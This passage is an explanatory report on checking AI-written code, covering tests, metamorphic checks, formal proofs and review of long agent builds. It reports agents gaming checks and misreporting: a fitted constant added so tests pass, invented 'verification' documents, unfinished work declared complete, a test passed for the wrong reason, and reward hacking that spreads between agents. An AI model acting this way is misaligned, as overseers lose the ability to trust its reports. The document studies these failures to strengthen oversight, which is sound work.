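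A toy example, unrelated to the solver's real equations, shows why that is risky. Suppose the right output is x², where x is a parameter usually set to 0.3, and the agent writes 0.3x instead. At x = 0.3, both formulas give 0.09, so the test passes. At x = 0.4, the right answer is 0.16 and the program gives 0.12, which is 25 percent too low.

The program also gives the wrong rate of change at the tested point, even though its output there is exactly right. At that point, x² rises at a rate of 0.6 and 0.3x at a rate of 0.3. Anyone who used the program for its rates of change, as users of a differentiable solver do, would get half the right value.

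### A constant with no meaning

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar case from a related project. Nguyen supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 12 working days while it built a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The program's outputs were compared with those of CLASS-PT, an established program. Near the end, two of the nine outputs were still wrong by 1 to 2 percent. The agent added a constant to one formula, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine outputs within 1 percent. Every test passed, so it saved the change as finished work.

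The constant did not exist in CLASS-PT or in the theory. When Nguyen asked what it stood for, the agent confirmed that it had neither derived nor copied the constant. The real fault was that one part of the program treated a blurring effect as equal in all directions, although the effect depends on the angle to the line of sight. A three-line fix made the constant unnecessary, and all nine outputs passed without it.

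The agent already had a written rule against "fudge factors", but it treated the constant as an ordinary free parameter. Nguyen argues that 0.27 would have given wrong predictions for any other set of cosmological parameters. The project did include tests at other parameter values, but those tests did not reveal the problem. Nguyen credits the discovery in one part of the paper to the question about what the constant meant, and in another to a test in which setting the constant to 0 raised errors above 1 percent.

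### A physics paper written through prompts

In *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025, using only text prompts. When an electron and a positron collide, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. The usual approximations fail at one value of the C-parameter, known as the Sudakov shoulder, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz had no program that already gave the right answer, but chose the task because an expert could check every step.

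After three days, the agent had written a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations, and its plots matched expectations. Schwartz then read the draft closely and found many errors, including these:

| Error | Why it looked right | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adjusted parameters until the plots matched | Theory and simulation agreed | Schwartz questioned a term that seemed wrong |
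| It dropped one source of uncertainty and smoothed the curve | The error band looked as a physicist would hope | The plot was too good |
| It copied the central formula from a different physical system | The formula looked natural, and the later results followed from it | Schwartz spent hours checking it |
| It wrote "verification" documents with invented coefficients | They reported that the formulas were consistent | Schwartz challenged the documents |
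| Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed some terms | All three models agreed | Schwartz went through the calculations |

The most serious error was the wrong central formula, which Schwartz also missed at first. The later results did follow from the formula, so checking that they did could not expose the error. After Schwartz told the agent which part was wrong and asked it to derive that part from first principles, the agent corrected the formula and recalculated the results.

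The agent could also do the standard checks but did not run them until Schwartz named them. One was whether the result reduces to a simpler known formula in the right limit. Each check took the agent about five minutes and exposed faults in the equations or the code.

The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), gives a smooth prediction where the older method produces an unphysical spike. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising the work and estimates that it would have taken three to five months without AI. His account covers one project and can include only the errors he found.

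### How often clean code gives a wrong answer

In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) measured silent errors on questions with known answers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Each question named the dataset to use. Necula ran every question three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 runs. An answer counted as right only if it used the right data and had the right values, form and unit.

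| What the agent received | Programs that ran properly, out of 90 | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 71 | 46 (65%) |
| The question and a guide to the dataset's codes | 69 | 23 (33%) |
| The same, with up to three attempts and error messages | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| The same, with up to three attempts and no error messages | 87 | 18 (21%) |

The guide helped because the agent had often selected the wrong data without it. The agent got 69 answers right with or without error messages. A program that counts the whole population instead of the labour force can run without crashing, so no error message reports the mistake.

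Some of these errors are worse than others. In the last two conditions, 28 of the 39 wrong answers had the wrong form or unit. A wrong unit can still mislead, since a fall in unemployment from 10 to 8 percent can be described as 2 percentage points or 20 percent. A wrongly labelled column is less serious. In an earlier run, Necula's instructions left out some of the required format, and the score in the third condition was 23.4 points lower, but much of that apparent error came from the scoring.

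In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested an existing data-analysis agent, DS-STAR, on more varied work, using 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. DS-STAR repeatedly checks its own work, but 405 of its results, or 41.8 percent of everything it delivered, looked normal and were wrong. The count includes only results that scored zero, so it leaves out partly wrong ones.

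In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying which rows to match, so the join paired each row in one table with every row in the other. This produced 25 rows instead of five, with no error message.

Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that blocks such a join until the agent states how the rows correspond. It also checks other steps against what the agent has already seen in the data. With RADAR, silent errors fell to 289, or 28.1 percent of the delivered results. Mistakes in combining and reshaping data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent, but mistakes in choosing the data only fell from 17.6 to 15.6 percent. Software can easily detect that a join has multiplied the rows, but whether refunded orders should count as sales depends on what the person asking wants to know.

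Experts sometimes cannot identify one right analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Two of the three human reviewers found no major methodological error in 31 of 40 analyses. Someone could therefore run an agent many times and report only the answer they prefer, and a reviewer who saw that one analysis might find nothing wrong.

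### Checks that need no known answer

Even if nobody knows a program's correct output, people may know how the output should change when the input changes. Metamorphic testing makes such a change and checks the result. Suppose a shop wants the average value of its completed orders. Doubling every price should double the average, and shuffling the orders should leave it unchanged. A program that fails either test is wrong, whatever the true average is. But a program that mistakenly includes cancelled orders passes both, because the mistake affects the original and the changed data in the same way.

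The toy formula shows how different checks catch different faults. Here the right formula is again x², and a tester knows only its value at x = 0.3, its value at x = 0, and the rule that doubling x should multiply the output by four:

| Program | Gives 0.09 at x = 0.3 | Gives 0 at x = 0 | Doubling x gives four times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (right) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3x | Yes | Yes | No |
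| 5x² | No | Yes | Yes |

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to whole analyses. They gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to an agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times, with changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming columns, adding irrelevant ones or telling the agent that the answer was probably yes. It also did 100 analyses on data in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately, which destroys any real relationship between the columns.

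For five datasets, the agent's average answer was yes and clearly differed from its answers on shuffled data. For another five, the average was no. The remaining dataset, about schools, averaged 55.8, but the answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to support a yes, which a user who ran the agent only once might not have discovered.

Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose the shop sends discount emails mainly to loyal customers, who would have spent more anyway. An agent that ignores loyalty will credit the emails with the extra spending every time. Shuffling does not expose the mistake, because it also removes the link between loyalty and spending.

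Conservation laws provide another check. In physics, energy can change form but the total must stay the same. Similarly, the shop's sales by region must add up to its total sales. A program can put an order in the wrong region and still pass, because the total doesn't change.

A fault of this kind occurred in *spectroxide*, a program that calculates tiny distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background. Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) supervised Claude Code as it wrote the program and about 400 tests. No open-source program did the same job, so they could compare it only with published results and theory. They describe five physics faults that passed every test. In one, when matter absorbed some of the added light, the program returned the energy as a simple rise in temperature. The energy should have heated the electrons first, which would have changed the spectrum differently,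 so the program got the shape of the spectrum wrong even though the total energy was right.

Many formulas have limiting cases, which are extreme or simple situations where the answer is already known. For example, if the shop sends no emails, their effect must be zero. A wrong formula can pass such a check trivially. At one point in Schwartz's project, the agent multiplied a simpler result by a correction factor. The formula correctly reduced to the simpler result when the factor was 1, but it did not describe the real physics.

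The tester also has to know the correct result in the limiting case. Ordinary matter cools faster than light as the universe expands, which leaves a very small distortion even if nothing adds energy. *Spectroxide* omitted this cooling by mistake. A tester who expected no distortion without added energy would have seen none and approved the program. The existing tests missed the fault because they used energies thousands of times larger than the effect. Baker and colleagues discovered it only when they read the equation in a draft of their paper. Separate AI reviewers then examined the repair and reported no remaining problems, but the same part of the program contained another fault.

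Checking units takes less work, and it would have caught another fault, which made one source of light about 100 billion times too weak. The faulty number had units where it should have had none. The 375 tests missed it because the agent had taken their expected answers from the program's own output. A units check can't detect a missing factor of 2, which has no units.

An analyst can also plant a signal in simulated data and see whether the analysis recovers it. The shop could simulate 10,000 customers, give a random half of them emails that raise spending by exactly 5 percent, and run the agent's analysis on that data. The estimate should be close to 5 percent. Over many simulations, a 95 percent margin of error should include the true value about 95 percent of the time. Rewolinski and colleagues did a version of this and found that the agent's answers generally became more positive as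 the planted signal got stronger.

This test is reliable only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real data. Because the simulated shop chose customers at random, an analysis that ignores loyalty would recover the 5 percent but greatly overestimate the effect in the real data. The planted signal should also be about as small as the real one is likely to be, since a program that finds a large effect may still miss a small one.

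Planting faults in the code can show which of these checks work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a new benchmark that does this, with faults such as a reversed sign or degrees confused with radians. When the researchers turned off an automatic check, a reviewing agent caught every fault that the check would have stopped. The agent also rejected 40 of 69 pieces of code with no planted fault, mostly because it considered their tests incomplete. Most of those objections identified real weaknesses in the tests or the code.

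## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave open

Most of the checks described so far run a program on particular inputs, so the program may still fail on an input nobody tried. A proof is based on the program's code instead, and can cover every input.

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that the shop's delivery function charges nothing on any order of £50 or more. There are two cases. If the total is above £50, `total > 50` is true and the function sets the fee to 0. If the total is exactly £50, the condition is false and the fee stays at £5, so the proof fails and the programmer finds the fault. After the programmer changes `>` to `>=`, the fee is 0 in both cases. The proof now covers every order of £50 or more, although nobody has run the function on any of them.

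In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent tries again.

Retrying also does less harm with proofs than with tests. If an agent submits 30 faulty programs, one of them may pass the tests by luck. An invalid proof can't pass by luck unless the checker is faulty, so an accepted proof is as convincing after a thousand failures as on the first attempt. This is true only if the agent cannot change the statement it has to prove.

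### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose the shop wants to sort its prices from lowest to highest, and an agent proves that for every list of prices, the function returns a list in ascending order. This function satisfies the statement:

```python
def sort_prices(prices):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two prices in the wrong order, so the checker accepts the proof. A single test that sorts 30, 10 and 20 would have exposed the problem.

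The statement must also require each price to appear the same number of times in the output as in the input. If it required only that every price in one list appear somewhere in the other, the function could turn 20, 10, 20 into 10, 20. With the stricter requirement, every input list has exactly one acceptable output, but the statement still doesn't limit how long the function takes.

### No crash on any input under 64 MB

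Machine-checked proofs about software used to take experts years. For example, the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in machine-checked proofs. Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

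The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, each with an entry point that passes generated input to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that these tests were converted automatically into formal specifications. A fuzzer can try only as many inputs as time allows, but Claude proved that no input under 64 MB could make the program crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own internal checks. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

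The proofs came to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The comparison with seL4 shows that proofs have become much cheaper, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does what its specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs only rule out certain kinds of failure. The rebuilt `less` ignored eleven of its options, yet it could still satisfy a no-crash property. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Anthropic's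 *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that software that breaks the unwritten rules for its behavior rarely fails in a way that automated tools detect. Claude did prove a stronger property in one case, showing that compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format.

The no-crash proofs also don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call, or copies of the libraries compiled for other processors. But the proofs apply to the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the libraries correctly.

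### A proof that nobody needed to read

Mathematics is the most favourable case. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero is a complex number with real part 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it, yet a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

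| What could have been wrong | How the communities checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement might not express the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| The code might not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code might prove some other statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
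| The proof checker might have a fault | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

The first check was manageable because the statement is short. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. The statement still depends on the definition of the zeta function, which could be wrong. But Loeffler and Stoll had also proved a classical theorem about prime numbers in the same project, which would have been difficult if their definitions were badly wrong.

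The last check resembles N-version programming, where separately written programs often turned out to share mistakes. Here, a false proof would have had to get past every checker, not just a majority. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

Individual mathematicians repeated the checks. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker finished checking the whole exported proof in under half an hour. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

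People are taking longer to understand the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's explanation, written with three AI models, was 265 pages long and relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

### When the specification is long

Few programs have a specification that fits in one sentence. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One property is that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The checker can examine the proof's roughly 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines it rests on, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. An error in those lines could leave a valid proof of the wrong property. The description of the processor can at least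 be reused for other programs.

For some software, a full specification may be about as long as the program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that Python has no precise written definition. In practice, the language is defined by the behavior of CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Their agents therefore translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line and proved theorems about the translations. The translations and proofs came to 613,318 lines and covered only 16 percent of CPython.

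The proofs are about the copies, so they apply to the real program only if the copies are accurate. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed it. Applying the proofs to the program therefore relies partly on ordinary tests. By the 3/n bound, a copy that matched Python on 30,000 random inputs could still differ from it on up to 0.01 percent of inputs.

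The work was still useful. To write a proof about a function, the agents had to state exactly what it does in every edge case, including those Python's manual does not mention. This led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

### Proofs in place of benchmark tests

The position paper *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), led from Stanford, argues that benchmarks for coding agents should require proofs as well as tests. Each round of stronger tests catches more faulty programs, but new kinds of fault can still get through. Tests also can't show that a program always finishes, because one that has run for an hour might stop a minute later or never stop. A proof can show this, for example by identifying a whole number that gets smaller at every step and cannot go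 below zero.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested how often current models could supply such proofs, using 342 small tasks from two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. Each task has a formal specification in Lean. A model wrote a function for each task, and if the function passed the tests, the model had 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification. If all 50 failed, the model had 50 more to prove that the function was wrong.

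| Model and benchmark | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The models proved only 66 of the 382 programs correct, and proved none wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the others are probably correct too, so the experiment measures how well these two models could write proofs. It does not show that the tests had let faulty programs through. The models were much weaker at proofs than those behind the Riemann result a few months later, so the proportions are probably out of date.

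In the second part of the paper, Amrollahi and colleagues took six real bugs from SWE-bench that the projects' own tests had missed, and wrote a Lean specification for each. In all six cases, the developers' fix satisfied the specification and the faulty version did not. The specifications had a median length of 28 lines.

One bug was in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A function was supposed to produce every rearrangement of a list that leaves no item in its original place. It compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. This made no difference for sorted lists, but given the list 1, 0, the function accepted 1, 0 as valid, although neither item had moved. The specification requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original list in every position.

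These cases show that short specifications can describe real bugs, but they are weak evidence that proofs would have prevented them. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote the specifications from reports of known bugs, and a programmer with the same report could have written a test using the list 1, 0. They also chose the six clearest cases from about 20 attempts, and some of the others relied on assumptions that did not hold in the rest of the project. The SymPy specification is incomplete in the same way as the first sorting statement, since a function that rejects every rearrangement satisfies it. Amrollahi and colleagues deliberately left it incomplete to target one bug. Unlike a single test, it would also catch any other mistake that lets an unmoved item through, whatever the list.

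### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Proofs about larger programs usually cover only part of what runs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent even if messages are lost or a server fails. They found 16 bugs:

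| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before writing the new version, so a crash in between lost both |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not require each request to take effect only once |
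| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The last row is strong evidence for proofs. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature systems without proofs had many bugs. IronFleet, the system with the least unverified code, also had no bugs in its connecting code. All three systems were research prototypes, so their bug counts may not be typical of finished products.

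One of the 11 bugs appeared in code generated from a verified function. The proof did not cover memory use, and if a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed another server.

IronFleet's specification did not require the program to discard duplicate messages, although its code did so. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a shop that processed both copies could charge a customer twice for one payment. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew about the omission and had not meant to prove that property. Someone who relied on the word "verified" could easily have assumed that they had proved it.

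*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, gives a more recent example. Fuzzing a compression program verified in Lean exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need in order to run.

### Checking the specification

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the right specification and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the research supports them. Amrollahi and colleagues also think the main way to game a proof-based benchmark is to exploit a specification that doesn't capture what people intended, since faults in Lean's checker are rare.

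The risk is greatest when an agent writes the specification as well as the program. It can misread the task in the same way in both, as it can when it writes its own tests, and the checker will accept a valid proof that the program meets the specification. A specification can also be empty. For example, "if an order is both above and below £50, delivery is free" is true of every program, because no such order exists.

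A person who reviews the specification may catch such mistakes, and can read one explicit statement instead of inferring a rule from many tests. A tester can also check whether the specification rejects outputs known to be wrong, such as an empty list for the prices 30, 10 and 20.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that applies mutation analysis to specifications. It disables parts of a program and runs the verification again. If the program still passes, the specification might not require what the disabled code did, as with IronFleet's duplicates. Some code is only there for speed, so a person has to decide whether each omission from the specification matters.

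When a good specification already exists, the agent's can be compared with it. Amrollahi and colleagues mention CLEVER, a benchmark that requires the agent's specification to be equivalent to the benchmark's own. An agent that specified sorting only as returning an ordered list would fail, even with a valid proof that its code did so.

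## Overseeing builds that run for days or weeks

A person can read a short specification and the patch that implements it, but Carlini's agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks. Someone who read 400 lines an hour, 40 hours a week, would need more than six weeks just to read them once.

Reviewers already struggle with much shorter work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. It also cites a study in which agents helped programmers with a first task, but the programmers understood the code less. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without an agent.

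*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of 239 people, 77.8 percent of whom said they had more proposed changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed changes made with AI less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote about a third as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on all changes in early 2024. Comments on changes with no sign of AI had also fallen by more than half.

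In longer builds, an agent also has more time to base further work on its mistakes, and people rely more on its own progress reports.

### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon measured what happens when nobody checks an agent's work between requests. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, along with the code as it left it after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the results.

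The agents completed 95 percent of requests on average when each one started from correct code. When they worked through whole chains of requests, the final code passed every hidden test in only 51 percent of attempts. That rate ranged from 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

We would expect much of this drop from small failure rates adding up. An agent with a 95 percent chance of completing each request has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 in a row (0.95^20). In the experiment, agents got through 39 percent of chains without failing a request or breaking anything that had worked. The 51 percent figure is higher because agents sometimes repaired earlier faults later in the chain.

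Another possible explanation is that agents write code that is hard to build on. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project. In one version, the agent had carried out all the earlier requests itself, retrying until its code passed the hidden tests. In the other, the project's developers had written the code. Across 11 models, the success rate averaged about 1 percentage point lower on agent-written code than on human-written code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The difference was statistically clear for only three models. For the first five models tested, the difference did not grow steadily as the number of earlier requests rose from 4 to 14.

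When agent-written code was correct, it was almost as good to build on as human-written code. The comparison leaves out cases where the agent never produced correct code, so it is less informative about the hardest projects.

The results were much worse when the earlier code was wrong. Across five models, the models failed about 9 percent of requests when they had completed the previous one correctly, and 27 percent when they had failed the previous one and nobody had pointed it out. These figures count only the new request's own tests, so they exclude the original failure.

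Part of the increase arises because difficult requests tend to come together. To separate the two effects, the researchers had three of the models attempt the same later requests starting from the developers' correct code:

| Model | Next request fails after a correct request | Next request fails after an unnoticed failure | The same requests as in the previous column, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
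| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison. The faulty code raised the failure rate by about 9 points for Claude Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, although the increase for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance.

Agents often broke their own earlier work. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added some decorators, which are labels that alter how a Python function behaves, in request 8. When it later had to change them, it no longer had that conversation. It searched the project's history for anything that depended on the old behaviour and found that the decorators had only just been added. It concluded that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned them, which broke two tests.

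The agents' own tests provided almost no warning. Agents ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions. Among submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3 percent failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.6 percent of all submissions.

### What a message from outside can repair

Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The five models repaired between 29 and 45 percent of their failures. After a successful repair, the agent failed the next request no more often than after work that was right from the start. Agents probably repaired the easier faults, so this comparison may make the repairs look slightly better than they were.

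With such a message after every failure, the ten models' average completion rate rose from 51 to 59 percent. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points. Telling the agent which tests had failed worked better, and doing so once helped about as much as three rounds of "verification failed".

Running a hidden check cost about a tenth of a cent in computing time, while the model's own work on a chain cost between $9 and $22 on average. The main expense is writing a good check for every request. Occasional false alarms did little harm, since completion fell by at most 2 points when the researchers wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten.

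AI reviewers could not replace the hidden tests. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them correct, and could write and run their own tests. On average, they gave the right verdict 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the faulty work, while the GPT models rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the correct work. The GPT models were also much more likely to accept faulty code if they had written it themselves.

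This seems to contradict Sion and April, whose fresh verifier caught nearly all the faults in an experiment. But those faults were planted in small programs with precise specifications, whereas the reviewers in BOBA had to find real mistakes that the author's own tests had usually missed. Some of the work counted as faulty may also have been acceptable. When an AI judge re-examined the unclear cases among 4,787 failed requests, it attributed 795 of the failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

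BOBA is the closest of these studies to measuring how mistakes build up over a long project, but its projects are small. Half of them had fewer than about 420 lines of code at the start of their first chain. A larger program has more places where a mistake could go unnoticed, but it may also have more tests.

### Reports that misread the evidence

Someone who cannot read all the code has to rely on the agent's account of its checks. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists weak self-verification among the problems agents had on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long tasks. Similarly, the agents that rebuilt `make` declared unfinished features complete.

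An agent can also run a check properly and misread the result. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gave two models records of 16 checks, some with information missing, and asked what each record showed. Of 128 responses, 122 contained a usable verdict, and all 122 verdicts were right. But 16 of those responses misreported facts from the record, and another 11 claimed more than the check had covered. A team that scored only the verdicts would have found no errors in the 122 responses, although 22 percent of them were misleading.

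The reverse also happened. In another of Gao's experiments, one model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight, it had the facts it needed but wrongly declined to give a verdict.

In one of the repair tasks, a test passed for the wrong reason. Programs often hold text in memory before sending it to the screen, and a command called `flush` sends it immediately. In Django, `flush` did nothing when a program called it through a certain wrapper. The model Qwen3-Coder left that command broken and instead made the wrapper flush after every write. The test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text, and checked whether any flush had occurred. It passed because the writes had triggered flushes. Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes before calling `flush`, and the test failed. The patch also introduced a crash on outputs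 that accept text but have no `flush` command.

In another task, an agent claimed to have fixed a fault although neither of the two required test suites had produced a result. The tests never ran because the agent's edit used an undefined name in a function that the test software needed to start.

Gao used small open models on short repairs and chose tasks where such problems were likely, so the study does not show how often leading agents misread their checks. It does suggest that a report on a long build should state which check ran, on which version of the code, and which operation produced the result.

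Agents that share a long build learn from one another's accepted work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, about a third of the agents that saw the cheats in the shared record still cheated.

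Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of them. Warnings from honest agents helped, especially before anyone had accepted a cheat. When a team running many agents marks a cheat as rejected, it should therefore probably also remove the cheat from the shared record and repair the test.

### A contract for what must be shown

Sion and April propose that people review evidence about the code instead of trying to review all the code. The central document, which they call a Verification Contract, states what someone must demonstrate before the program is released.

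Take the shop's requirement that retrying a payment never charges the customer twice. The process would work like this:

1. Before any coding, a person or an agent drafts the contract and a person approves it. It might require that a second request with the same idempotency key creates no second charge, even if the customer logs in again or the program crashes halfway. It should also require that two separate purchases are both charged, because otherwise a program that never charged anyone would satisfy it. The contract states what evidence each item needs and lists open questions, such as how long a key remains valid.
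2. A verifier that has not seen the code writes tests for every item. The builder never sees these tests, and the verifier cannot change them later.
3. After the builder has written the program, the verifier reads it and adds tests for likely weak points. It cannot edit the program.
4. When a test fails, the verifier sends the builder a counterexample without the test code or a suggested repair. For example: "Pay £20, lose the connection before the reply, and retry with the same key. The service records two charges." The builder may object if this contradicts the specification.
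5. The builder repairs the program and the verifier runs all the tests again, for a limited number of rounds.
6. The verifier reports the evidence for each item and lists what it could not verify.
7. A person decides whether to release the program.

The builder in this example might write code that charges the card and then saves the key. If the program crashes between those steps, the retry finds no saved key and charges the card again. If the code saves the key first, a retry after a crash between the steps finds the key, treats the payment as complete, and never charges the card.

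Jarmak describes a safer method. The program first records the charge it is about to make and the key it will use. It then sends the charge and the key to the payment company. If it crashes, it resends the request with the same key. The payment company must recognise the key and return the earlier result, or else flag the payment for someone to investigate.

This repair relies on an assumption about another company's system, so it belongs in the report. A report on the repaired program might look like this:

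| What the contract requires | Status | Evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| A retry after a lost reply creates no second charge | Verified | Random sequences of payments and retries found no violation |
| The same is true after a crash | Verified | Tests stopped the program after each step |
| Two separate purchases are both charged | Verified | Tests used different keys with equal and unequal amounts |
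| Two servers receiving the same retry at once create only one charge | Not verified | The test environment has only one server |
| The payment company recognises a repeated key | Not verified | The tests used a stand-in for the company |

The person deciding could ask for a test with two servers, run a small trial with the real payment company, or accept the risk. Sion and April avoid a single score because nobody has established how to combine such different kinds of evidence. A score of 95 percent could hide that the missing 5 percent concerns double charges.

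The contract suits long builds mainly because it grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than with the amount of code. It can still be long. The manual for a program like `make`, for example, describes a great many features. A tired reviewer may approve a long contract without reading it properly, and a mistake in it would then affect all the tests based on it.

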